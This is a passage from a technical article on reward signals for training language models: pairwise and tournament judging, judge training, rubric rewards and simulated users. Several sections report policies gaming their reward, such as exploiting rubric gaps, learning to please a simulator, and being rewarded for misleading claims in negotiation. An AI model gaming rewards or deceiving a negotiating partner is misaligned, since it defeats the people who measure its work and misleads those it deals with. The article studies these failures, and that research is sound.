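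The win rate ignores how much better one story is than another. If the judge ranks four stories without ties, they get the same win rates whether it can barely tell them apart or they differ greatly. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation can't recover this information, because the win rates have already lost it. Judging each pair in both orders helps. If the judge's choice between B and C flips with the order, each gets half a win, and the advantages become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If every choice flips, all four advantages are zero, so a group that the judge can't rank no longer affects the policy.

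Expected scores have a different problem when the judge reasons first. When Bai and colleagues had their judge reason before choosing between A and B, the reasoning usually stated the choice, so the probability of the chosen letter was close to 1 even in doubtful cases. They got better results by forcing the probabilities into the range from 40% to 60%. A judge that reasons before giving a score from 1 to 10 would probably behave similarly, so its expected score would be almost the same as the integer it chose.

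Whitehouse and colleagues combined scoring with comparison. Their judge scores both answers in a pair, and each answer's reward is its average score over all its comparisons. This keeps some information about the size of the differences between answers.

A score that hardly varies is useless for training. *QUEST* (2026), a system for training research agents, ran into this problem with two scoring methods. When the judge scored reports one at a time, about half the scores came out close to the maximum. The judge then compared each report with one by a stronger teacher model, and the policy lost nearly every time. If all the rollouts in a group get the same score, they all have an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Comparing rollouts with each other makes identical scores less likely, because the average win rate is always one half, however good or bad the group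 is.

### The cost of comparing

Each of G rollouts has G − 1 possible opponents. Counting every pair once gives

$$\frac{G(G-1)}{2}$$

comparisons, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the judging. A group of 32 needs 496 comparisons, or 992 judge calls if the judge sees both orders, instead of 32 calls for pointwise scoring, and each call has more text to read. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which concerns image generation, gives this cost as a reason for using pointwise rewards.

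Waiting time grows more slowly than the number of calls, because a judge can process many requests at once. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), also on image generation, reports that switching from pointwise to pairwise rewards in groups of 16 raised the number of requests per step from 64 to 480, while judging time rose only from 5 to 22 seconds.

Developers can also skip some of the comparisons. The method in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) divides the group into random pairs, so each rollout has one opponent. With the four stories above, it might match A with B and C with D. Then B loses and C wins, although the judge would have preferred B to C. Whitehouse and colleagues tried comparing every rollout with one chosen at random, the pivot. If D is the pivot, A, B and C all win, and only a judge that also gives scores can separate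 them.

Tournaments are a compromise, since strong rollouts meet several opponents and weak ones drop out early. *IRPM* (2026) describes a knockout method whose comparisons grow roughly as n log n for n rollouts. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) reports that running three tournaments per prompt took 21 judge calls, compared with 28 for judging all pairs, and cut training from 89 to 68 hours. The tournament-trained policy also scored 6.03 points higher on long-form writing than the all-pairs one, so more judge calls don't guarantee a better reward.

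### Training the judge

Any capable language model can act as a judge if it gets a suitable prompt, but many developers train theirs first. The oldest method fits a scalar reward model, which gives a number without any reasoning, to labelled preferences. For an answer y_c that the labeller chose and an answer y_r that the labeller rejected, training minimizes

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

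where r is the model's score and σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If both answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, it falls to 0.31. The labels can come from people or from a stronger model, as they did for the small judges that Liu and colleagues trained on gpt-oss-120b's grades.

A judge can also learn to imitate a stronger judge's reasoning. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA had two large open-weight models, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-R1, explain which of several solutions to a mathematics or coding problem was best, then trained its own model on the explanations and verdicts. The teacher can also be a copy of the judge that is given more information. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), the copy sees an expert's rubric and which answer is better on each criterion, while the judge in training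 sees only the two answers and has to propose its own criteria. This method still relies on expert knowledge from outside the model.

Reinforcement learning is a third option, because the judge's verdict can be checked once the right one is known. The judge writes several critiques of the same pair, each ending in a verdict, and gets a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns that the critique and the verdict can be inconsistent under this scheme. With only two options, a judge that guesses gets the full reward half the time, whatever its reasoning. *EnGRICH* (2026) therefore describes a reward for the critique too. One model lists up to five points that should decide the comparison, and another checks how well the critique addresses them, without seeing the judge's verdict.

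A judge that is more accurate on a fixed test doesn't necessarily train a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports an experiment with judges from different stages of training, in which the most accurate judge didn't train the best policy.

### Meta's RLLM

RLLM, short for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model, trains the judge on answers written by the policy it will later score. Whitehouse and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, as the policy and Qwen3-32B as the judge. The policy wrote 16 answers to each problem in a set of difficult mathematics and science problems, and GPT-OSS-120B marked each answer correct or incorrect. The team built a balanced set of 18,774 examples from the marked answers and used reinforcement learning to train the judge to reproduce the marks. The judge then supplied the reward for training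 the policy on 3,000 mathematics problems, without access to reference answers.

The policy's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions depended strongly on the judge:

| Source of reward | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 35.2% |
| Best of three scalar reward models (7B) | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompt only | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on its own answers | 37.8% |
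| GPT-OSS-120B, prompt only | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompt only | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Qwen3-8B's answers | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's answers | 43.4% |

Whitehouse and colleagues also used a rule-based checker with an answer key on problems it could grade reliably, which brought the policy to 39.6%. So on these tests the best judge was a better source of reward than the key. They point out that a judge can also find errors in the working, whereas the checker compares only final answers.

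Training the 32-billion-parameter judge on the policy's answers raised the judge's accuracy from 70% to 81%, but the policy scored only 1.5 points higher than with the untrained judge, and it did worse on one of the five competitions. Judges trained on other models' answers also became more accurate on those answers, but the policy did slightly worse with them than with the untrained judge. This is a problem for longer training, because the policy keeps changing and gradually becomes a different model from the one whose answers the judge was trained on.

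Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that a capability gap between judge and policy is essential. Their main evidence is that training the 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge its own answers left its judging accuracy at about 57% and didn't improve the policy any further. But even without that training, using the model's verdicts as rewards had raised the policy's accuracy by 3.6 points, as one would expect if any judge better than chance provides some signal.

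These comparisons keep the policy fixed, so the gap between judge and policy widens only when the judge improves. They show that better judges help, but not that the judge has to be better than the policy. If it does, developers of the strongest models have no suitable judge to use. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* cautions that much of the benefit in its own experiment, which used a 27-billion-parameter judge and a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, may have come from a strong model teaching a weak one.

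For open-ended requests, the 1.7-billion model judged its own rollouts with only a prompt, so there was no capability gap at all. Whitehouse and colleagues trained it on 1,000 real user requests, then had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 compare its answers with a fixed set of answers from another model. They varied how many rollouts the judge read at once:

| Method | Sets judged per 8 rollouts | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | ArenaHard 2.0, hard prompts | ArenaHard 2.0, creative writing |
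|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 37.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| One at a time | 8 | 40.1% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Pairs with a pivot | 7 | 41.0% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| All pairs | 28 | 43.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| All sets of three | 56 | 42.0% | 10.1% | 13.1% |

The judge read each pair in both orders, so comparing all pairs took 56 calls, seven times as many as pointwise scoring. On hard prompts, more judging gave better results, and pointwise scoring gave no improvement. In creative writing, even the method with the fewest judge calls nearly doubled the win rate, and the differences between methods were within or close to the margin of error. Athene-RM-8B, a scalar reward model that writes no reasoning, did about as well in creative writing, at 15.8%. No people rated the answers, so the policy may have learned to write what GPT-4.1 rates highly.

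## Scoring answers criterion by criterion

A judge that gives one overall verdict has to weigh accuracy, safety, completeness and style all at once. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese conversations, argues that such verdicts are hard to reproduce, hide the reasons for the score and require a strong judge. A rubric splits the verdict into several narrow questions. For a medical answer, the judge might check whether it warns about bleeding and whether it suggests a safer drug. A program then combines the judge's answers into a reward.

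### The weighted sum

Each criterion k has a weight w_k, which is positive for a merit and negative for a fault. Let s_k be 1 if answer y to prompt x fits the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Dividing by the total of the positive weights gives a perfect answer a reward of 1, however long the list is.

Suppose a user asks whether her 68-year-old father, who takes warfarin, can take ibuprofen for back pain. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and adding ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding. The policy writes four answers. Answer A gives the right warning. B gives the same warning but then suggests that he stop the warfarin for a week and take ibuprofen instead. C says either ibuprofen or paracetamol is fine. D only tells her to ask a pharmacist.

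| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against taking ibuprofen with warfarin | +5 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Explains the risk of bleeding | +3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Suggests paracetamol | +3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Uses plain language | +1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Suggests stopping warfarin without asking a doctor | −6 | no | yes | no | no |
| Reward | | 9/12 = 0.75 | 6/12 = 0.50 | 4/12 = 0.33 | 1/12 = 0.08 |

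All four answers use plain language, so that criterion cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

Some systems avoid negative weights by rewording the fault as a merit. Here, the criterion would become "does not suggest stopping warfarin", with a weight of +6. This shifts and rescales all four rewards in the same way, so GRPO's advantages don't change.

### Rubrics as Rewards

The best-known test of this kind of reward is *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The researchers built two sets of about 20,000 questions each, one in medicine and one in science. They gave the questions, with reference answers, to a stronger model (GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science) and had it write a separate rubric for each. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall (a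 common mistake).

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. It wrote 16 answers per question, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and training ran for 300 steps of GRPO. The team compared two ways of combining the criteria:

- With explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the results. Essential criteria counted 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls, reworded as merits, 0.9.
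- With implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

In the first of three main baselines, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the second, it also saw the reference answer. The third used the same four generic criteria for every question, such as being concise and containing correct information. It did worse than the question-specific rubrics, which Gunjal and colleagues attribute to generic criteria missing what a particular question requires.

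They tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of work on rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the benchmark's 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. A model with a good average on this benchmark can still fail dangerously. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that worst-case performance is about a third lower and that models remain unreliable in emergencies.

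The version of the study at the 2026 ICLR conference reports relative gains over the direct-score baseline of "up to 31%" on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The first version reported a 28% gain on HealthBench, and Scale AI gives the absolute scores behind it. The direct-score policy earned 24.9% on a HealthBench subset and the rubric-trained policy earned 31.9%, a difference of 7 percentage points. On GPQA-Diamond, a 7% relative gain would take a policy from, say, 35% to about 37.5%.

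Both results favoured implicit aggregation, which also needs fewer judge calls. With 16 answers and 7.5 criteria, it takes 16 calls per question, while checking every criterion separately takes about 120. Scale AI concludes that a capable judge's overall view is better than a simple formula, but the formula it tested may have been a poor one. Under the published instructions for writing rubrics, pitfalls begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and carry negative weights. Unless the team reworded these before scoring, the explicit formula would have rewarded the mistakes they describe.

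HealthBench also served as training data. For a second experiment, the team kept 1,000 of its conversations for testing and trained policies on about 3,500 of the others:

| Training method | Score on the 1,000 test conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct score | 23.9% |
| Score with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
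| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Here the best model-written rubrics gave a 50% relative gain over the direct score, partly because the training and test conversations came from the same collection. Rubrics written by physicians did about as well, scoring 34.8%. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed scoring with a reference answer, but the difference was 0.3 percentage points, which is probably noise.

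A rubric without a reference answer still beat the direct score by about eight points. Rubrics written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same size as the policy, led to a score of 31.9%. Using a 72-billion-parameter model, about ten times larger, added less than a point, for a score of 32.7%, and using GPT-4o led to 34.2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a rubric at all. This is some support for the claim that a closed loop can improve a policy, although the judge was still a separate model.

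Rubrics also helped weak judges the most. In another comparison, a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 22.0% without rubrics and 26.7% with them, while with a 14-billion-parameter judge the difference was only 0.1 points. The team also tested the judges directly by having o3 write a worse copy of each of about 3,000 approved HealthBench answers. Judges of every size more often scored the original above the copy when they had a rubric. But deliberate damage is probably easier to spot than the differences between one policy's rollouts.

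The main weakness of the HealthBench results is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the finished policies, so it was not an independent judge. Grading against the physicians' criteria reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller, but it is more independent evidence that the policy improved because that benchmark has an answer key.

### Who writes the criteria

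Experts are the obvious people to write the criteria. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark in finance and law, experts wrote criteria weighted from −10 to 10, and independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. But Chen and colleagues describe this as too expensive for routine use, and a training set may need a new rubric for each of tens of thousands of prompts.

Models can write rubrics at that scale, but they need something to base them on. A model that sees only the prompt tends to write criteria about coherence and clarity, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which has the model search for facts, constraints and common mistakes first. *OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, contrasts responses to the same prompt and derives explicit constraints and more general principles from the differences. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) starts from comments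 that experts left in the margins of documents. Its rubric for research proposals grew from five criteria to nine, with more specific conditions. In all six fields tested, the new rubrics covered the experts' criteria at least as well as the old ones, though they contained slightly more unsuitable items on average.

Developers can also train a model to write rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that rubrics from a generator trained by reinforcement learning gave a better reward for training research agents than GPT-5's rubrics or general ones written by people. The generator's training signal came from human preferences, so the method reduces human work but doesn't eliminate it.

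In the most closed version, the policy writes its own criteria. Chen and colleagues describe several such systems, including EvoLM, which uses the same weights to write the rubrics and answer the prompts. If the model hasn't learned that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, it will leave the warning out of both the answer and the rubric.

### Splitting and filtering

A rubric can make a judge worse. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o chose the better of two answers on JudgeBench, a test with 350 difficult pairs. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with a rubric it had written from the prompt alone.

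Recursive rubric decomposition (RRD) starts with eight sample answers to the prompt, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o writes a first list of criteria, then splits any criterion that more than two of the eight answers satisfy. For example, "gives safe advice" might become "advises against ibuprofen" and "lists signs of bleeding". After each split, one filter removes criteria that overlap with others on the list. Another removes any criterion on which an answer by Llama3-8B, a weak model, scores higher than one by GPT-4o. This second filter relies on the stronger model's answer being better in every respect, so it may discard a valid criterion on which the weaker model did well. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the average list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

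Shen and colleagues justify these steps with a bound on the judge's error. Let μ be a vector of how strongly each criterion points to the better answer, Σ the covariance of the criteria's errors, and w the weights. If the errors vary equally whichever answer is better, then

$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{2\,w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

The bound falls when criteria are informative and rises when their errors are correlated. For m equally good criteria with equal weights, where any two errors have correlation ρ, the fraction in the exponent is as large as it would be for

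$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent criteria. At ρ = 0.25, a list of 20 is worth about 3.5 independent criteria, and even an endless list is worth only four. Spending more compute on longer rubrics therefore stops helping unless the new criteria measure something different.

RRD corrects for this by removing the correlations and then giving equal weight to what is left. It can estimate the correlations from unlabelled answers, so this step needs no human verdicts. The full method raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench to 73.3%, compared with 70.0% when the same criteria had equal weights. On a larger set of human preferences, it raised accuracy from 67.1% without a rubric to 73.7%.

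Much of the gain depended on the second strong model. When all the sample answers came from GPT-4o, accuracy on JudgeBench reached only 62.3%. GPT-4o apparently learned more about what to look for from another good model's answers than from further thinking about its own.

Shen and colleagues then trained two small policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B, on 4,000 real user prompts, with GPT-4o writing the rubrics and GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Qwen's training reward rose by 150–160% with RRD and by only 10–20% with earlier kinds of rubric. These percentages are weak evidence of quality, because each method measured progress with its own rubrics, and a rubric full of hard criteria leaves more room to improve. The RRD policies also did best on two benchmarks with separate criteria, which is better evidence. On the hard part of HealthBench, where models also did the grading, Qwen gained 16.0 percentage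 points in following instructions and 12.5 in completeness, but only 5.5 in accuracy.

### Adding deterministic checks

A program can check some criteria with less compute and more reliably than a judge can. For the lighthouse story, a program can count the words while the judge scores the ending. Gunjal and colleagues point out that the usual reward from a checker is a rubric with a single criterion, so the program's results and the judge's scores can be added in the same sum.

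*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses such a mixture to train agents that search for information and write reports:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{rubric} + 0.2\,R_{format} + 0.2\,R_{cite} + 0.1\,R_{search}$$

The last three terms reward the report's format, the quality of its citations and the agent's use of search. A program can easily check format and tool use, though judging a citation may require reading the source. Under these weights, a report that meets none of the rubric's criteria can still earn half the maximum reward. But once every rollout in a group has the right format, the format term cancels out and the rubric has more influence on the update.

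Rubric rewards have also been used to train released models. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a model that searches for sources and writes answers with citations, trained with a weighted rubric for each question. The judge scored each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, so an answer could earn partial credit on a criterion. The paper argues that concrete criteria leave less room for a judge's biases and make scores from different runs easier to compare.

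### Missing, overlapping and outweighed criteria

A rubric doesn't penalize a fault that nobody listed. An answer to the warfarin question could tell the father to take as much paracetamol as he needs, though an overdose can destroy the liver. It would still earn three points for suggesting paracetamol under the rubric above, which has no criterion about the dose. *C2* (2026) lists missing constraints among the errors in model-written rubrics, along with irrelevant and contradictory criteria. *C2* trained a model to write more discriminating rubrics, but the share of rubrics with too many constraints rose from 12.5% to 18.8%. The gaps are probably larger for fiction, because it is easier to list what a story should contain than to say what makes a sentence dull. Policies can learn to exploit such gaps during training.

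Overlapping criteria give points twice for the same thing. In the warfarin rubric, an answer that says "no, because he could bleed" gains eight points from one short sentence, because the warning and its reason usually come together. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of reasoning, therefore requires each criterion to test one fact that no other criterion tests. Its example of a bad pair is "Bob is the victim" and "Larry killed Bob", because the second also identifies the victim. *GIM* would change the second to "Larry was the killer". Careful wording can't remove all correlation between criteria, because a policy that is good at one thing is often good at another. RRD's weights address the correlation that remains.

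The sum itself causes a third problem, because enough small merits can outweigh a serious fault. The four warfarin answers have an average reward of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.24, which gives these advantages:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct warning | 0.75 | +1.37 |
| B: correct warning, but stop the warfarin | 0.50 | +0.34 |
| C: ibuprofen is fine | 0.33 | −0.34 |
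| D: ask a pharmacist | 0.08 | −1.37 |

The update makes B more likely, even though stopping warfarin could cause a stroke. It makes D, which is unhelpful but safe, the least likely. Changing the penalty from −6 to −8 would give B a negative advantage, but B would score below D only if the penalty were larger than 11. Each additional merit that B has and D lacks would raise that threshold.

The explicit formula in *Rubrics as Rewards* has the same weakness. Under the instructions for its medical rubrics, an answer missing an essential criterion is invalid. But the formula gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0 and important ones 0.7, so meeting two important criteria outweighs missing an essential one. A judge that reads the whole rubric and gives one score can treat the omission as decisive, which may be another reason implicit aggregation did better.

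Developers can instead make some criteria mandatory, so an answer that fails one gets no reward. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, requires this for any insight that separates a correct answer from an incorrect one. *MetaRubric* (2026) has a separate severity level, "contraindication", above the usual grades of importance. A mandatory criterion would reduce B's reward to zero, but it also makes the reward depend heavily on a single verdict. If the judge misreads one sentence in A, A gets no reward even though it is the best answer. If every rollout fails the criterion, as may happen early in training, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

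## Simulated users and environments as the source of reward

With either an overall score or a rubric, the judge rates an answer as a finished text, but some effects of an answer appear only after the user replies. Suppose a woman asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper without mentioning that she wants to read it aloud at her father's birthday. A judge given only her request and the story can't detect that the policy should have asked who the story was for.

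A simulator is a model that plays the user. It responds to the answer with the user's next message instead of rating it, and the reward depends on how the conversation goes from there. A judge may still score the result, but its input then includes what the answer led to.

### One simulated conversation

The developers first give the simulator a persona and a goal, both hidden from the policy. Here the persona is an impatient retired teacher, and the goal is a gentle 600-word story for a father who once kept a lighthouse. The simulator opens with a vague request for a story about a lighthouse keeper, and the policy responds.

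If the policy asks who will read the story, the simulated teacher mentions the birthday, and the policy can then write something suitable. If it writes a story straight away, it might write a bleak one about a drowning, and the teacher would have to ask for another. The two models take turns until the simulator ends the conversation or they reach a fixed limit.

The end state determines the reward. The simulator can rate how satisfied its character is, or a judge given the hidden goal can score the conversation. Suppose the conversation that began with a question scores 0.8 and the other scores 0.5. The update makes the model more likely to begin with the question, even though a judge that saw only the first messages might have scored the one containing a story higher. Each rollout is now a whole conversation, but the rest of the training loop stays the same.

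### CollabLLM looks a few turns ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each answer by the conversations it is likely to lead to. Let t be the conversation up to and including the policy's answer m, f a possible continuation, g the user's hidden goal and R* a score for the whole conversation. The reward is

$$\text{MR}(m \mid g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid t)}\left[R^*(t \cup f \mid g)\right]$$

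To estimate it, GPT-4o-mini plays the user for a few more turns, and a program averages R* over the sampled continuations. R* is higher when the final result matches a reference solution and when a judge finds the conversation engaging. It is lower the more text the user has to read and write.

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B, and the users wanted help with documents, code or mathematics. One version trained on pairs of better and worse answers that it generated during training:

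| Policy | Documents: overlap with the target article | Code that passes the tests | Correct mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Starting model, with a prompt to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Trained model | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues summarize these results as an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the prompted model. In mathematics, the relative gain of 32% is a rise of four percentage points.

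Looking ahead changed which answers earned a reward. In one coding example, the starting model wrote a function immediately, making several assumptions the user hadn't asked for. A helpfulness judge rated this answer above one that first asked about the details, but the look-ahead reward was clearly higher for the one that asked. On documents, looking one to three turns ahead gave better results than any reward for the immediate answer.

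The training also helped real users. Wu and colleagues had 201 online workers write a document with help from one of the three models. Among those who used the trained model, 56.9% rated their document between 9 and 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the starting model, and they finished about 10% faster. In a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%. But it directly answered only 72% of clear ones, down from 90%, so it had partly learned to ask even when it didn't need to.

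The simulated users provided many conversations at little expense. The human workers received $10 per conversation and took 28 minutes on average, so a thousand of their conversations would cost $10,000. But the reward also used reference solutions, including human-written articles, so the gain did not come from simulation alone.

### RLVER uses a simulated user's mood

CollabLLM uses the simulator only to continue the conversation, while *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also takes the reward from it. Each simulated user has a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting sympathy while asking for advice. After every message from the policy, the simulator reasons about how its character would feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and replies in that mood. The conversation ends when the user is satisfied, when the score falls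 to 0 or after ten turns. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

The researchers, at the Chinese company Tencent, used DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, to play users in 500 scenarios. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, whose average emotion score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 scored by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its mathematics score barely changed. In ordinary chat, its score rose from 37.8 to 62.1, still well below GPT-4o's 80.9.

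Wang and colleagues call the reward verifiable because the simulator derives each change in mood through set reasoning steps. But no program can check whether a person would feel the same, as a unit test can check whether code works. The same simulator gave the training rewards and the test scores, so the rise to 79.2 mainly shows that the policy learned to please DeepSeek-V3's characters. Its replies came to include more praise and expressions of empathy, while advice stayed rare. That may be good emotional support or just an easy way to raise a score that measures only mood.

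Wang and colleagues also trained policies against a more demanding simulator, which accepted 33% of the policy's approaches instead of 52% and revealed less about the simulated user's feelings. This produced a worse policy than training with the easier simulator, even when the test used the demanding one. On that test, the policy trained with the demanding simulator scored 44.7, compared with 59.6 for the other. They suggest that a reserved user gives a weak policy too little feedback to learn from.

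### Sotopia-RL assigns credit after the conversation ends

A single reward for a ten-turn conversation doesn't show which message deserved it. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, work on this problem in a simulated social world, where two models with private goals negotiate, persuade each other or cooperate. GPT-4o reads each finished conversation and gives it a score G for how well one side achieved its goal. It also gives each of that side's messages a share A between 0 and 1, according to how much the message contributed. The message's reward is

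$$r_t = G \cdot A_t$$

so a message with a share of 0.5 in a conversation that scored 8 gets 4. GPT-4o rates messages in the same way for building the relationship and for learning about the other side, and the final reward averages the three. Yu and colleagues then train a reward model to predict these values from only the conversation so far, and this model supplies the reward while the policy trains.

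One of their experiments kept the judge (GPT-4o), the policy and the training method the same, and varied only how much of the conversation the judge read before rating each message. The policy's goal score reached 7.81 when GPT-4o read the whole conversation, but 6.69 when it read only the preceding messages. A policy that had only imitated GPT-4o's conversations scored 6.76, so the training improved on imitation only when the judge saw the outcome.

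GPT-4o had supplied the ratings for training, so Yu and colleagues also asked people to score the conversations:

| Policy | GPT-4o's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, Sotopia-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Trained on the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Trained on all three aspects | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Human raters agreed with the ranking, but their scores showed only half as much improvement over the earlier method as GPT-4o's did. Moving from one aspect to three added 0.60 to GPT-4o's score and 0.09 to the human score. Yu and colleagues rule out reward hacking because the gains held with five conversation partners and five model judges, but the human scores suggest that much of the gain from the added aspects appears only when models do the judging.

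Rewarding outcomes can also encourage bad behaviour. Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim may help one side get a better deal in a negotiation. Rewarding the outcome would then reward the claim too, unless another part of the score penalized it.

### Simulated tools and websites

Policies that book flights or search the web need an environment to act in as well as a user. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, simulates an airline and a shop, with databases, tools and company rules. The environment runs on ordinary programs, and a language model plays only the customer. At the end of each task, a checker compares the database with the expected state.

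Even this checker measures something different from what customers want. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people play the customer. Of the conversations the checker had marked as failures, these people rated 70.6% successful, and of those it had passed, they rated 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Later audits found errors in the benchmark, which may explain some of this disagreement.

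A language model can also simulate tools by writing the search results or web page that a real site would return. This saves developers from building a copy of the site, but the simulated page contains only what the model knows or makes up. If the simulated shop always has the right shoe size in stock, the policy never learns what to do when that size is sold out. Developers can test the simulator by sending the same request to the real tool and comparing the two replies, which is easier than testing a simulated user because that requires people.

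### How closely simulated users resemble people

Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, all with the same customer-service agent. Their index runs from 0 to 100 and averages four measures of behaviour, one of how often the agent succeeds and one of how the user rates it. For behaviour, it compares a rate M among simulated users with the rate H among people:

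$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives it a score of 48 out of 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the overall index, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

Most simulators made the agent's work easier than people did. These simulators gave all the details at once, rarely wrote short messages and politely changed their approach when the agent made mistakes. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulators. GPT-5.1 also rated the agent as far more humanlike in these conversations than people did.

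Other studies found similar differences. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite expressions in 39.2% of simulated users' turns and 19.9% of real users' turns. In *TRACER* (2026), users simulated by Gemini and Doubao models were recognizable mainly because they lacked human imperfections such as typos and unfinished sentences. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to simulate customers was much more convincing in that respect.

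These comparisons mostly concern style, and a policy might still learn useful habits from a simulated user that is too polite. Whether the simulated user reacts to a particular answer as a person would matters more for training. Huang (2026) tested this in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* by having simulators write the next message in real conversations where the assistant had either challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time after a challenge and 8.2% of the time after an endorsement. One simulator based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

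That simulator's reactions depended on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it disputed 21% of the assistant's correct positions and 49% of its incorrect ones, while real users disputed 19% and 24%. A policy trained with this simulator would often meet resistance when it said something false, but real users let most such mistakes pass. Three other simulators reacted to challenges and endorsements much as real users did.

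Telling simulators to behave more like people doesn't reliably help. In *Lost in Simulation*, prompting them to be less polite narrowed some of the gaps. But when Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings, GPT-5-mini's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, because the prompt made some habits more human and others less so. *SimulatorArena* (2025) still describes conversations with real users as the gold standard, though costly.

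### Changing only the simulator

An unrealistic simulator could still train a good policy. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training the same 3-billion-parameter policy against different simulated users, while keeping the judges, their instructions and the training algorithm fixed. Three of the simulators were a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model prompted to act as a user. The fourth was the same model fine-tuned on messages people had written to chatbots, taken from the public WildChat collection.

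The first two columns of scores give the judges' average ratings, out of 100, of the policy's conversations with two of the simulators. The last two give its win rate against the starting model, first on a benchmark of real requests and then with people:

| Simulator in training | With the prompted simulator | With the fine-tuned simulator | Real requests | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.5 | 60.9 | – | – |
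| Prompted | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Prompted, with real opening messages | 87.6 | 78.2 | 59.9% | – |
| Prompted, with varied personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 61.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

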